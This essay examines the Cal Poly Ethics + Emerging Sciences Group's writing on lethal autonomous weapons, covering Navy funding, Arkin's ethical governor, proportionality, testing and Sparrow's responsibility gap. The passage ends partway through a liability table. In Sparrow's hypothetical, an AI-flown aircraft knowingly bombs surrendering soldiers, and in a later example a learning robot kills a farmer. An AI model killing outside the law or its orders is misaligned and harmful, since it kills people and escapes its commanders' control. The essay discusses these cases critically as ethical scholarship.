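# The Cal Poly Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group on lethal autonomous weapons

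## The Cal Poly group and its advice to the Navy and the CIA

The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group is a research group in the philosophy department of California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly), in San Luis Obispo. Its members study the ethics and risks of new technologies. Since 2008 they have written at length about lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments and scholars still disagree about that definition, and they disagree more heatedly about whether such weapons could comply with the laws of war, who should be held responsible for the deaths they wrongly cause, and whether states should prohibit them in advance. Members of the group have written on all these questions, but they share no fixed doctrine and their views have changed over the years.

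### From nanotechnology to military robots

Patrick Lin, a philosopher and the group's director, started it in 2007 with Keith Abney, who lectures in philosophy at Cal Poly. Until then, Lin had worked largely on nanotechnology. According to his university profile, *Patrick Lin*, he edited two collections on the ethics of that field and held a National Science Foundation grant for it from 2006 to 2009. Public interest then grew in the robots that American troops had taken to the Iraq War. Abney told Mustang News, Cal Poly's student newspaper, that he and Lin teamed up to write about them with George Bekey, an engineer who had founded the robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher and now the associate director, joined in 2015.

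The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, paid for the new work through two awards. Kahmann, also writing for the student newspaper, put the total at about $90,000 between 2007 and 2009, which is very little for defence research. The second award was a general grant to build up applied research at Cal Poly. Opava, Arens and colleagues (2011) reported to the Navy on some thirty projects under that grant in *The California Central Coast Research Partnership*. They listed Lin's study of robot ethics under "force protection", along with an underwater robot for tracking squid and a method for designing piers to withstand earthquakes.

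*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008) is dated 20 December 2008. The group released it on 2 February 2009 with a press notice, *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, 2009), in which Lin commended the Navy's research office for its foresight.

The Cal Poly group said early on that it did not want "to encumber research on autonomous military robotics" but to guide it responsibly. Its reasons were partly practical. The makers of genetically modified food had waited for the public to react, and the backlash had stalled them. The Pentagon seemed to be heading the same way, since its roadmap for unmanned systems from 2007 to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics". Congress, meanwhile, wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015, and the group feared that a rush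 to meet those dates would put badly designed machines into the field. As an example of the danger, it cited a semi-autonomous cannon belonging to the South African army that malfunctioned in October 2007, killing nine friendly soldiers and wounding fourteen.

The group expected militaries to adopt robots and wanted them to do so safely. It wrote of a "presumptive case" for using robots in battle, which puts the burden of proof on those who object.

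### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A Predator drone, a Phalanx gun and a landmine can all kill with no soldier nearby, but they differ in how much they do by themselves. The Predator was an unmanned armed aircraft that could fly itself to a set of coordinates. It was remotely piloted rather than autonomous because an operator, in Nevada for instance, decided whether to release the missile.

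The Phalanx is a rapid-firing 20-millimetre gun mounted on warships. Its radars search for incoming missiles, and its computer tracks them, evaluates the threat, fires, and checks whether it has hit. In automatic mode nobody has to approve the shot, so the Phalanx fits the definition of an autonomous weapon fairly well. But it fires at missiles, and only as a last line of defence, so it is very different from a weapon that hunts people in a town.

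A landmine needs no operator either. It explodes when something heavy enough presses on it, and whether that counts as "selecting" a target is debatable. Lin and colleagues define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts, where thinking means something more deliberative than a mechanical switch. A mine is not a robot by that definition, since otherwise a trip wire would be one too. They are inconsistent about whether a mine is autonomous, allowing in the body of the report that it may be but calling the idea incoherent in an appendix. This inconsistency stems from a technical account they cite, which measures autonomy by how long a machine can go without checking back with a person. By that measure a mine has infinite autonomy. They set the measure aside because their ethical concern is with machines that may make choices nobody foresaw, and a pressure switch makes no choices.

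Some weapons can be fired by a soldier or switched to a fully automatic mode in which they fire on their own. One is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin built for the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. Because the army presumes that anyone who enters the zone is an enemy, the gun does not have to distinguish friend from foe.

Military writers describe the human role in terms of a "loop". With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until that person decides. With a person on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while someone watches and can veto its actions. With the person out of the loop, nobody can intervene. A Hoover Institution essay on the US Air Force's plans described a scenario in which a single "mission commander" is in touch with a whole swarm of drones, and called being on the loop only a step away from being out of it. That seems right, because a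 veto is useful only if the supervisor has time to use it. Lin and colleagues were already asking in 2008 how much time a supervisor would need to override a robot's decision to fire.

Just war theory, which is much older than autonomous weapons, covers when a state may go to war (*jus ad bellum*) and how it may fight (*jus in bello*). Most writers keep the two separate. For example, a soldier who took part in the My Lai massacre was guilty whether or not the Vietnam War was just. Two duties govern the fighting. Discrimination, which lawyers call distinction, requires soldiers to tell combatants from civilians and never to target civilians. Proportionality forbids harm to civilians that is excessive relative to the military gain. Lin and colleagues described proportionality more broadly, as a ban on using more force than the goal requires. In their example, an army may use artillery to drive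 the enemy off a hillside, but not a nuclear weapon that kills everything for miles around.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, hopes to build robots that break these rules less often than human soldiers do. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, has argued that when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, there may be no one we can fairly hold responsible. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a treaty against such weapons.

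### The In-Q-Tel briefing

By 2011 the intelligence agencies were interested too. On 9 November Lin gave a talk called "Robots, Ethics, and National Intelligence" in Arlington, Virginia, at an event hosted by In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture-capital arm. On 14 December The Atlantic published an article based on the talk, *Drone-Ethics Briefing* (Lin, 2011), under a more dramatic title that presented Lin as having told the CIA about drones. The blogger Low (2011) reprinted the text two days later in *Not Just the Skies, Robots Are Taking Over the Battlefield*.

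In *My CIA briefing on robot ethics*, a post of the article's opening on a Stanford site, Lin explains that the agencies invited him because they did not want public criticism to catch them by surprise. Such criticism could derail programmes, waste resources and lose them support abroad. He adds that many officials also sincerely wanted to do the right thing.

Robots usually get the jobs that are dull, dirty or dangerous, such as long patrols, cleaning up after a chemical attack, and clearing roadside bombs. Lin proposed a fourth D, dispassion. A robot feels no malice, hatred or hunger, and lack of sleep does not impair its judgment. It might therefore commit fewer of the crimes that soldiers commit in anger, and its cameras might deter nearby soldiers from committing them. Lin took the idea from Arkin and mentioned that Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, was sceptical.

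"Dispassion" combines two claims, one much stronger than the other. A machine does not hate anybody because of how people build it. The claim that it will kill fewer innocent people is a forecast, and it does not follow from the first, because rage is only one reason civilians die in wars. Another is mistaken identity, and Lin himself observed later in the talk that a robot has trouble telling a terrorist who points a gun at it from a girl who points an ice cream cone. Human weakness also remains in the system while tired people in Nevada still operate the machine. Lin noted that some reports suggested drone operators were at risk of post-traumatic stress after following their targets on video for days and then seeing the bodies.

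The article opens with its strangest scenario, in which a robot helps interrogate prisoners. Doctors had monitored the vital signs of prisoners under interrogation, which is hard to reconcile with their duty to do no harm (nonmaleficence, in medical ethics). A robot would not be bound by the Hippocratic oath. It could monitor a prisoner's pulse as well as a doctor can, give injections, and even inflict pain in a more controlled way, without the malice that makes a human interrogator go too far. Lin said he was speculating and not recommending any of this.

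Still, he wrote that robots could "solve the dilemma" of using physicians, which is true only if the dilemma is the physicians' alone. Their oath exists to protect the patient. Replacing the doctor with a robot leaves the prisoner suffering just as much and removes the one person present with a professional duty to object. The doctor is probably still complicit, since somebody with medical training has to tell the machine how much pain a heart can stand. The example also shows a limit to dispassion as a virtue. It helps when cruelty comes from temper, but it makes cruelty more reliable when the cruelty is policy.

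Other scenarios in the text that Low reprinted involve deception. The CIA had recently used a fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan to collect DNA that might lead to Osama bin Laden, and real aid workers had suffered as a result. Lin wondered whether robotic mosquitoes could have collected the DNA instead. He also described Trojan horses, such as a captured enemy robot sent home with a hidden surveillance device. The laws of war prohibit perfidy, which is treachery such as posing as a Red Cross worker, and he thought that a machine disguised as a harmless animal might exploit the same trust.

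He also asked whether a robot with better sensors than its commander could refuse an order to destroy a safehouse that turned out to be full of noncombatants. He argued that a robot that never missed might be unlawful even if it hit only combatants, because the International Committee of the Red Cross bans weapons that kill more than 25% of their victims in the field. He overstated the law, since the Red Cross suggested that figure in the 1990s as one test for weapons that cause needless suffering, but states never adopted it. The question of whether war requires some chance of survival for the other side does not depend on the figure.

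Lin was looking 10 to 15 years ahead, and that period has now passed. There is no publicly known case of a robot supervising an interrogation or a mosquito stealing DNA, but spies work in secret, so the lack of public evidence does not prove much. The Trojan horse method he warned about has been used, in cruder forms than he described. In September 2024 thousands of pagers that Israel had packed with explosives blew up in the hands and pockets of Hezbollah members and of people near them. In June 2025 Ukraine hid attack drones in cabins on lorries, drove them deep into Russia and launched them at bomber bases. Unlike the Trojan horses Lin described, the pagers were not robots and the drones were not gifts.

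Later events have borne out the police scenarios. Lin had pointed out that SWAT teams already used robots to deal with hostage-takers and could use them to deliver other items. In 2016, police in Dallas used a robot to deliver a bomb that killed a gunman. *Sleepwalking Into Our Future*, Tanner's 2021 article in Cal Poly's magazine, reports that New York's police had tested a remotely operated robot dog for dangerous scenes such as a hostage crisis. It also cites a United Nations report that one side in a March 2020 skirmish in Libya had used a lethal autonomous weapon. The UN report did not say that the weapon killed anyone.

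Lin's worst mistake was to think machines were unlikely to take over psychological work, such as winning an informant's confidence, which takes humour and other social tricks. Chatbots now do a good deal of this work, and some users confide in them more readily than in people. Lin had looked for the danger in the robot's body, sensors and weapons, but much of it has come from machines' ability to hold a conversation.

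### The ethicist as cover

At the end of the article, Lin wrote that integrating ethics helps to win the moral high ground, "perhaps the most strategic of battlefields". He meant this as encouragement, but Sharkey had warned in 2007 that such encouragement might lead a military to cite the ethicists and scientists it consults as its justification for going ahead, while doing nothing about the risks they describe.

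Lin and colleagues took up this objection near the end of the 2008 report and gave three answers. Defence organisations have practical reasons to address the risks seriously, because ignoring them will cost more later. Outsiders can judge how serious an organisation is by how much it spends on the research. And if an organisation ignored its experts, everybody would notice. Lin and colleagues conceded that by then it might be too late for those harmed.

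None of the three arguments is very strong. The practical reasons for being ethical are also reasons for looking ethical, which is easier. Spending is a poor measure because keeping up appearances also costs money, and the people who proposed this measure were the ones being paid. Even by that measure, $90,000, part of it from the same source as the money for the squid, does not suggest that the Navy was deeply concerned about ethics. We also can't rely on everybody noticing, because outsiders can't compare the advice with classified conduct, and the same researchers complain in their conclusions that much of the work on military robots is probably secret.

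According to Kahmann, the group drew up tests that a robot should pass before anyone gives it the capacity to kill: it must not kill civilians, it must be able to understand the rules of war, and terrorists must have little chance of turning it against its owner. A better answer would have been to announce that if the Navy fielded such a robot without these tests, the group would consider its work misused and say so publicly, which would have given outsiders something definite to check.

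The Navy's funding does not mean that the Navy bought the group's conclusions. The group disclosed the funding on the cover of its report. Its consultant, Peter Asaro, later became one of the best-known advocates of a ban, and the group thanked both Sharkey and Sparrow for helpful discussions. Lin raised moral objections to these weapons at the United Nations in 2015. The grant's aims were also so general that the Navy had little occasion to influence the conclusions.

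If the funding influenced the report, it more likely affected what the authors treated as open to question. They rejected a pause in research mainly because the dangers did not seem imminent, which is a real argument. But they added that a cautious approach is "inherently in tension" with the outlook of robot engineers and of military planners looking for better tools. That describes what the engineers and planners want, but gives no reason to let them have it. The authors might have written the same sentence with a different funder, and nobody can tell from the report.

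Jenkins has since described the general problem more sharply than the 2008 report did. He told Tanner that much of the technology ethics on sale in Silicon Valley is "ethics washing", and that companies often have an incentive to fake it. He meant technology firms, but a defence ministry that needs public support has the same incentive. The group has continued to work for the Pentagon, whose Chief Digital and AI Office gave it a grant for 2024 to 2026 to assess the risks of military AI.

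## Can a robot fight more justly than a soldier?

Ronald Arkin thinks robots can behave better in war than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and that this would save civilian lives. Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him may have two seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber or a frightened civilian. If he waits and the driver is a bomber, he dies. A robot can wait, because if the car explodes, the army loses a machine rather than a person.

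Engineers can also leave out fear and anger, the advantage Lin called dispassion. Arkin expects robots to have better sensors than people, including radar that sees through walls, and to combine information from many sources faster. He hopes robots will avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks this partly explains why the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed a fighter was diving at them, although the ship's computer showed the aircraft climbing.

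But computers misidentify aircraft too. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile system's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the American crew shot it down, killing both airmen. Arkin counts the Patriot among the autonomous weapons already in service.

### What the Army surveys measured

Arkin's evidence of how soldiers behave comes mainly from a survey that an Army mental health team carried out in Iraq between August and October 2006. The 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines surveyed answered anonymously. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. The two services differed more on other questions.

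| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know what to do | 28% | 31% |

These numbers are bad, but they are not a count of unlawful killings. The Army defined mistreatment as stealing from a noncombatant, damaging property needlessly, or hitting or kicking someone (Wood 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, which supports Arkin, calls the number of war crimes that troops admitted in this survey "staggering", but the Army's definition does not justify that word. The acting surgeon general, Gale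 Pollock, understated the problem. She told reporters that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, although a tenth of them had reported mistreating people or property.

The survey does support one part of Arkin's case. Angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants, so a fighter that cannot get angry should mistreat them less often. But some human weaknesses protect civilians. Arkin cites a Second World War study in which only 15% of the soldiers interviewed had fired at the enemy during an engagement. Historians have since disputed that figure, but if it is even roughly right, many soldiers have a reluctance to kill that a robot would lack.

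Arkin's evidence also comes from a kind of war in which he would not yet use the robots. The misconduct in the survey took place during a counterinsurgency campaign. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls his research "baby-steps" and says that robots will outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily". He has in mind narrow tasks alongside human troops in wars between states, not the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time.

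### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory designed software called an ethical governor, named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines from running too fast. The software sits between the program that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When that program proposes to fire, the governor turns the available information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital". It checks these against a list of prohibitions, mostly from the laws of war, and a list of obligations from the mission's rules of engagement, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. The robot may fire only if the attack breaks no prohibition and meets at least one obligation. Otherwise the governor blocks the shot and reports the reason.

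A permitted shot still has to be proportionate. The software starts with the most effective weapon and looks for the release point that would do the least harm. If the harm is still too great for the importance of the target, it tries a weaker weapon. The limits come from a table with five levels of military necessity, which allows no collateral damage at the lowest level and a large amount at the highest. The researchers made up these values for the demonstration.

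In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but risked killing the people in the taxi.

The simulations show that software can apply a rule once it has the facts, but not that a robot can get those facts. Arkin's team assumed that engineers would find a way to tell combatants from civilians accurately enough, which is the hardest part of the job. The funeral example is also less reassuring than it looks. The soldiers were lawful targets, and the rule that saved them would not have applied if they had buried their comrade in an open field. A human pilot might have held fire out of respect for a funeral anywhere, though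 the law does not require it.

### What the Cal Poly group took from Arkin

In 2008, Lin and colleagues followed Arkin in aiming for a robot that breaks the rules less often than people do, rather than a perfectly ethical one. They called this goal "a low standard to satisfy". In *Robots in War* (2009), Lin, Bekey and Abney cited the Army survey as a reason to develop such robots and added that a later survey had found similar results.

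They also borrowed the idea that a robot could obey the laws of war and its rules of engagement instead of a full morality. One advantage is that engineers don't have to wait for philosophers to agree on which moral theory is correct. The law is also already written down, and governments have accepted it.

The group overstated one supposed benefit in writing that a robot would refuse immoral orders, "unlike human soldiers who are trained to unfailingly follow all orders". American soldiers are trained in their duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, though many have failed in it. A robot that follows the law would also carry out a cruel order if it were lawful.

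The report was optimistic about proportionality. A robot would calculate the least force needed to achieve the military goal, and the report called it "easy to imagine" that, after testing, the robot would do this as well as a person. The report predicted that discrimination would be trickier, because a robot has to recognise civilians as well as soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

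No army can avoid harming civilians altogether, so the report turned to the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about actions with both good and bad results. An attack that will kill civilians may be permissible on four conditions:

- The attack is not wrong in itself, as when it is aimed at combatants.
- The good result comes from the attack and not from the civilian deaths, which rules out terrorising a population into surrender.
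- The good result is important enough to make up for the deaths.
- The attacker foresees the deaths but does not intend them.

An army might therefore bomb a base where doctors and cooks work, provided it avoids their sleeping quarters and attacks when few of them are on site.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer thought the doctrine of double effect was too lenient on soldiers, since they can easily avoid intending a death while doing nothing to prevent it. His principle of double intention also requires them to try to reduce the danger to civilians, even if that increases the danger to themselves. The report pointed out that Walzer does not say how much danger they must accept, such as whether infantry must go in on foot when a guided bomb would land within a few feet of the target, or how low a pilot must fly.

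A robot makes these questions easier to answer, because its commander can send it closer without risking a soldier's life. This is the best argument in Arkin's programme, and Lin and colleagues were right to take it seriously. They concluded that once a robot can discriminate as well as a human operator, the rules of just war might "permit or even demand" its use.

The argument depends on the robot being exposed to danger without protecting itself, and later in the report the authors hesitated over this. A military robot might cost anything from $100,000 to several million dollars, which raises the question of whether it may defend itself when a civilian threatens to smash it. An enemy could also capture and reprogram a robot that never fights back. The authors said that some compromise might be necessary. But any permission for self-defence brings back some of the soldier's reason to shoot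 first, and an army with few robots will want to permit more of it.

### One general and five civilians

The report also became less optimistic about proportionality when it discussed how to program a robot to judge it. It asked whether an army may kill one high-ranking combatant if the attack will also kill five civilians or do $10 million of unnecessary damage. A robot may need an exact number, but the rules do not provide one.

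A programmer can always make up a number, as Arkin's team did for its table. Armies set numbers too. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for air strikes they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. But that threshold only determined who had to make the decision, not how many deaths were acceptable.

The military value of killing a general depends on the circumstances. Killing one who is about to order an attack on a city may justify a great risk to bystanders, while another of the same rank may be waiting to surrender. If the army fixes the acceptable number of bystander deaths in advance, the robot treats the two men alike. If the robot works out the number itself, it has to judge how the war is going and what difference this death would make. When the report called proportionality simple, it treated this judgment as the same task as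 calculating the smallest bomb that will destroy a house, which is much easier.

Soldiers do not have an exact number either, so this does not prove that they would choose better. But it does mean that we cannot score a robot's proportionality decisions as right or wrong the way we can score its recognition of a tank, which is a serious problem for a standard based on counting mistakes.

### Testing for parity

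The report would allow deployment once extensive testing shows that robots' mistakes are, on average, no worse than those of the typical soldier. It gives the example of a girl who chases a ball towards a robot in a building known to harbour terrorists. The robot might shoot her, but so might a nervous soldier. The report suggests that a robot that would probably do no worse than the soldier may be good enough for now.

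Arkin (2009) reported in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* that 66% of respondents to his online survey wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. The sample was mostly young men from America and Western Europe, and respondents from the military and government were more inclined to accept equal standards.

There is good reason to ask for more than a good average record. Soldiers make different mistakes, but a thousand robots with the same software may all make the same one. An average over past attacks is little help in detecting a flaw that appears only when the enemy changes its uniforms.

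Testing also faces what the report calls the first-generation problem. Designers usually discover a new machine's faults by using it, and with an armed robot they may discover them when somebody dies. The report proposed testing in stages, beginning in artificial settings with no people. The robot would have to pass increasingly hard tests and would meet civilians only at the end.

This is sensible, and much stricter than what a hurried army would do on its own. But the report presents it as a solution to the problem and, a few pages later, explains why it isn't one. Battlefields differ from test ranges in ways nobody can fully anticipate, and users still find errors in ordinary software after years of testing.

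Comparing robots with soldiers would also require a discouragingly large sample. If soldiers wrongly attacked someone 4 times in 100 and robots 3 times in 100, a tester would need roughly 5,000 attacks by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Simulation can easily supply thousands of attacks, but the result would then depend on how accurately it represents combat.

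Noel Sharkey had discussed using the robots at first only in "kill boxes", areas of heavy fighting where commanders loosen the rules of engagement because they presume that civilians have fled. The report suggested that a kill box might also serve as a training ground. It also suggested armed robot sentries for closed perimeters, and compared the risk to that of keeping guard dogs.

A kill box, an area assumed to contain no civilians, is a poor place to train a robot to tell civilians from combatants. If the civilians really have left, the robot gets no practice at recognising them, and a perfect record there is no evidence of how it would perform in a market town. If some have stayed, perhaps because they are too old or ill to leave, they are still legally civilians, but the robot is operating as if they were not there. A sentry gun behind a fence with clear warnings is easier to justify.

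Records from real wars could in principle provide better evidence than any test. A fair comparison would count how often robots and human units, on similar missions and with similar information, attacked people they should not have attacked and how often they rightly held fire. Arkin's 2010 paper contains no such comparison, and in 2008 the Cal Poly group wrote that whether robots could soon do as well as soldiers "remains unknown". Hit rates are not a substitute, because a drone's accurate strike on the wrong lorry still counts as a hit.

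### Robots that make war easier

Even a robot that passed every test might leave civilians worse off. In a hypothetical case, soldiers carry out 100 attacks and 4 are wrongful. Robots err in only 3 attacks out of 100, so they pass the report's test. But because robots are cheap and do not get tired, commanders send them on 300 attacks, and 9 are wrongful. The army's error rate has fallen by a quarter, but its number of wrongful attacks has more than doubled. To avoid increasing that number, the robots would have to err in no more than 4 attacks out of 300, or about 1.3 in 100.

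Robots could instead reduce the total harm. They might replace heavier weapons such as artillery, or the additional attacks might end the war sooner. Arkin's cautious robots might also attack less often than soldiers. The total harm is what matters to the people who live there, and we cannot infer it from parity per attack.

Peter Asaro, Robert Sparrow and Sharkey made a related objection, that robots could make wars more frequent. If a leader can fight without soldiers dying, one of the main political deterrents to war disappears, and leaders may go to war more casually. Lin and colleagues agreed that there was "something sensible" in this but gave two replies.

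Asaro and others predicted that leaders with robots would start more unjust wars. One reply was that robots do not change whether a war is just, since it must still respond to a real wrong, be a last resort, and do more good than harm. That is true, but theft is also equally wrong whether or not people lock their doors, and there is more of it when they don't. The reply does not address whether leaders would start more unjust wars.

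The other reply was that the objection would also count against body armour and battlefield medicine, which reduce losses for the side that has them and which nobody thinks armies should give up. This refutes the claim that making war easier is always wrong, but not the more modest claim that it is a drawback to weigh against the lives a weapon saves. Armour still leaves soldiers in danger, so a leader has to explain their deaths to voters. An army of robots might remove that danger almost entirely.

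The report also suggested that overwhelming robotic power might deter war, as nuclear weapons seem to have done. But this comparison supports the opposing argument, because nuclear weapons deter leaders who expect terrible losses at home if they start a nuclear war, and Asaro worried about leaders who expect none.

The critics lack evidence of how much easier robots would make it to go to war. They also need to consider wars that ought to be fought. The report accepted that states may sometimes intervene to protect people from their own government, and governments often refuse because they fear casualties. Robots would make those interventions easier too. I still expect making war easier to do more harm than good, because leaders can easily describe their own wars as rescues, but that is a judgment about politicians that experiments on robots won't settle.

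### Killing for no reason

Ryan Jenkins has questioned whether making fewer mistakes would be enough, even if robots did so. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, found many existing philosophical arguments against autonomous weapons weak and offered two of their own. Both start from the idea that whoever fights must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them, according to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

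Their first argument is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a set of rules, because any list, however long, will get some case wrong that a decent person would get right. This is a strong objection to the ethical governor, and the example of the five civilians supports it. It is weaker against a machine that learns from examples, because nobody has to write out the judgment as rules.

The second argument applies even if a machine might do as well as people, or better. The machine would still not act for the right reasons, because it does not act for reasons at all. Purves and colleagues compare it to a sociopath who joins the army and kills only lawful targets, but does not care about the moral reasons for sparing everyone else. Some sociopaths get into every army, but we would be disturbed by a government that set out to recruit thousands of them, however good their record. The philosophers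 think a policy of deploying autonomous weapons is similar.

The argument fits the just war tradition, in which intentions have long mattered. It also makes it odd that the 2008 report applied a principle of double *intention* to a machine. Arkin's software can search for the release point that kills the fewest people, which may be all that the people below care about, but it does not intend to spare them.

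*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply, presents the argument as showing that deployment is impermissible even if the weapons decide as well as humans. Purves and colleagues argued more carefully that there is a strong reason against letting machines make life-or-death decisions, but that a large enough moral advantage over human soldiers could outweigh it. They did not say how large the advantage would have to be. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies that real soldiers do not always act as ideal ones would, and that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is better than a person who will only probably act for the right one.

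That reply seems right about the soldiers we actually have. It is also unclear whether the objection treats the robot as a tool or an agent. If the robot is only a tool, the reasons that matter belong to the person who sent it, as they do with a missile. If it is enough of an agent for its own reasons to matter, someone has to explain why it cannot have any. Purves and colleagues also accept an awkward consequence of the argument: a landmine that could tell a soldier from a child would be open to a serious objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine, because only the clever mine chooses whom to kill. Yet a family that had to cross the field would clearly prefer the clever mine, and Purves and colleagues agree that it would be better at telling lawful targets from unlawful ones.

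In a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Jenkins, Purves and Michael Skerker concede that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much to a combatant whether a machine or a person kills him.

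## Who is responsible when a robot kills unlawfully?

Even if combatants have little reason to care whether a machine or a person kills them, their relatives may want to know whom to blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an unmanned aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The artificial intelligence flying it has made no mistake. It knows they want to surrender and kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should charge instead. His argument runs as follows:

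1. An army fights justly only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When a truly autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, we cannot fairly hold the programmer, the commander or the machine responsible.
3. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise as the minimum respect we owe our enemies. If nobody answers for killing them, we treat them like vermin, and their families never learn who killed them or why. The premise also matters in practice, because courts can't deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute. He allows for accidents, and condemns a weapon only if it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.

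For the second premise, Sparrow considers each party who might be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target. If it also learns from experience, it will make choices they could not predict, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. Blaming the commander looks more reasonable, because an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But shells do not choose where to land, and Sparrow argues that the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it.

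The remaining candidate is the machine itself. To punish it, we would have to make it suffer in a way that would move us to pity if it were innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person whose destruction we would have to mourn as we mourn a soldier's, so the army would lose its main reason for building it.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal, calls the picture behind this argument incoherent. The article has an obvious point in its favor: if the machine truly decides, it should be responsible, and if it doesn't, it is a tool. Sparrow's best answer is the child soldier. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real decisions that the commander does not control, yet is too young to bear full responsibility for them. So there can be something between a tool and a responsible agent, though the child's commander still seems to be at fault.

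### The robot as slave

Lin and colleagues replied to Sparrow in 2008. They first suggested, by analogy, that if parents may raise a child to join the army, engineers may train a robot to do the same. But they recognized that the child, unlike the robot, grows up able to choose another career. Their main reply uses this difference to support their case.

They argued that a military robot would have a "slave morality", because it could choose only how to pursue goals that other people set. It would therefore lack autonomy in the sense they took from Immanuel Kant, the freedom to choose one's own ends. A soldier who pleads that he was only following orders could have disobeyed, even if the consequences would have been terrible, but a properly programmed robot could disobey only by mistake, so it is not to blame. It is a tool, and people are responsible for the tools they choose. The commanding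 officer who deployed the robot is to blame, unless it had a fault the officer did not know about, in which case the programmer or manufacturer is.

A robot's ability to learn would not change this, because engineers would divide its software into two parts. The robot could revise the part that chooses how to pursue its goals, but not the part that holds the goals themselves, which include the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The group wanted engineers to do whatever it took to prevent "rampancy", in which a machine rewrites its own basic goals.

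Part of this reply attacks a claim Sparrow never made, since he also thinks we cannot blame the robot. The two sides also use "autonomous" differently. Sparrow says that a fully autonomous agent has in some sense chosen its own ends, which a robot with a slave morality by definition cannot do. He nearly concedes the argument for simpler weapons. If autonomy means only that a weapon is sometimes unpredictable, he writes, the analogy with existing weapons "may be close enough", and the commander is responsible.

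Still, Sparrow's worry applies even if a robot cannot choose its own goals, as long as it can choose whom to kill as a means to them. The aircraft in his example might bomb the prisoners because doing so serves its commander's goal of winning quickly. The laws of war mostly restrict means, so the 2008 reply works only if engineers can stop the robot from departing from those laws as well as from its goals.

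It is hard to make a learning robot obey laws that the group itself admits are vague. Suppose a robot patrols a road where most of the men it sees digging at night are burying bombs. It learns to treat digging at night as a hostile act, and then it kills a farmer clearing an irrigation ditch. The robot still has the instruction "never attack civilians," but it has changed how it decides who counts as a civilian. To prevent this, engineers would have to stop the robot from changing its interpretation of the law as well as the wording, and it could then learn very little about whom to shoot.

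By the group's rule, the commander is to blame for the farmer's death, since the robot had no hidden fault and learned as its makers intended. We usually blame people for harm they could have foreseen. An officer who knows that the robot keeps learning in the field can foresee that it may learn something dangerous, even without guessing what, and would be reckless to leave it unsupervised among farmers. But suppose the robot had passed every test and its record matched that of human soldiers, which is the group's own standard for deployment. The officer has then done what the group permits and is still "rightly to blame" for the death, which can't be right. An army could greatly reduce the problem by switching off the learning before deployment, so that the deployed robot is the one the testers examined. If it then kills the farmer, investigators can at least ask who approved that version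 and on what evidence.

### Dividing the bill

The 2008 report is more careful in its chapter on the law, to which Peter Asaro contributed. The chapter separates civil law, which makes people pay for the harm they cause, from criminal law, which punishes them. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays if it negligently failed to warn users of a danger it knew about or to guard against one it should have foreseen. Manufacturers often defend themselves by showing that they followed industry practice, but that is a weak standard in an industry as new as armed robots.

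Courts can also divide fault by percentage. In a hypothetical case, a patrol robot at a roadblock mistakes a family's van for an attack and kills the driver. A court sets the compensation at $1 million and finds that four parties contributed.

| Party | What it did wrong | Share of fault | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Knew that its recognition program failed in dust, and did not warn the army | 40% | $400,000 |
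| Camera manufacturer | Supplied a faulty lens | 10% | $100,000 |
| Maintenance unit | Left in a weak battery that slowed the sensors | 20% | $200,000 |
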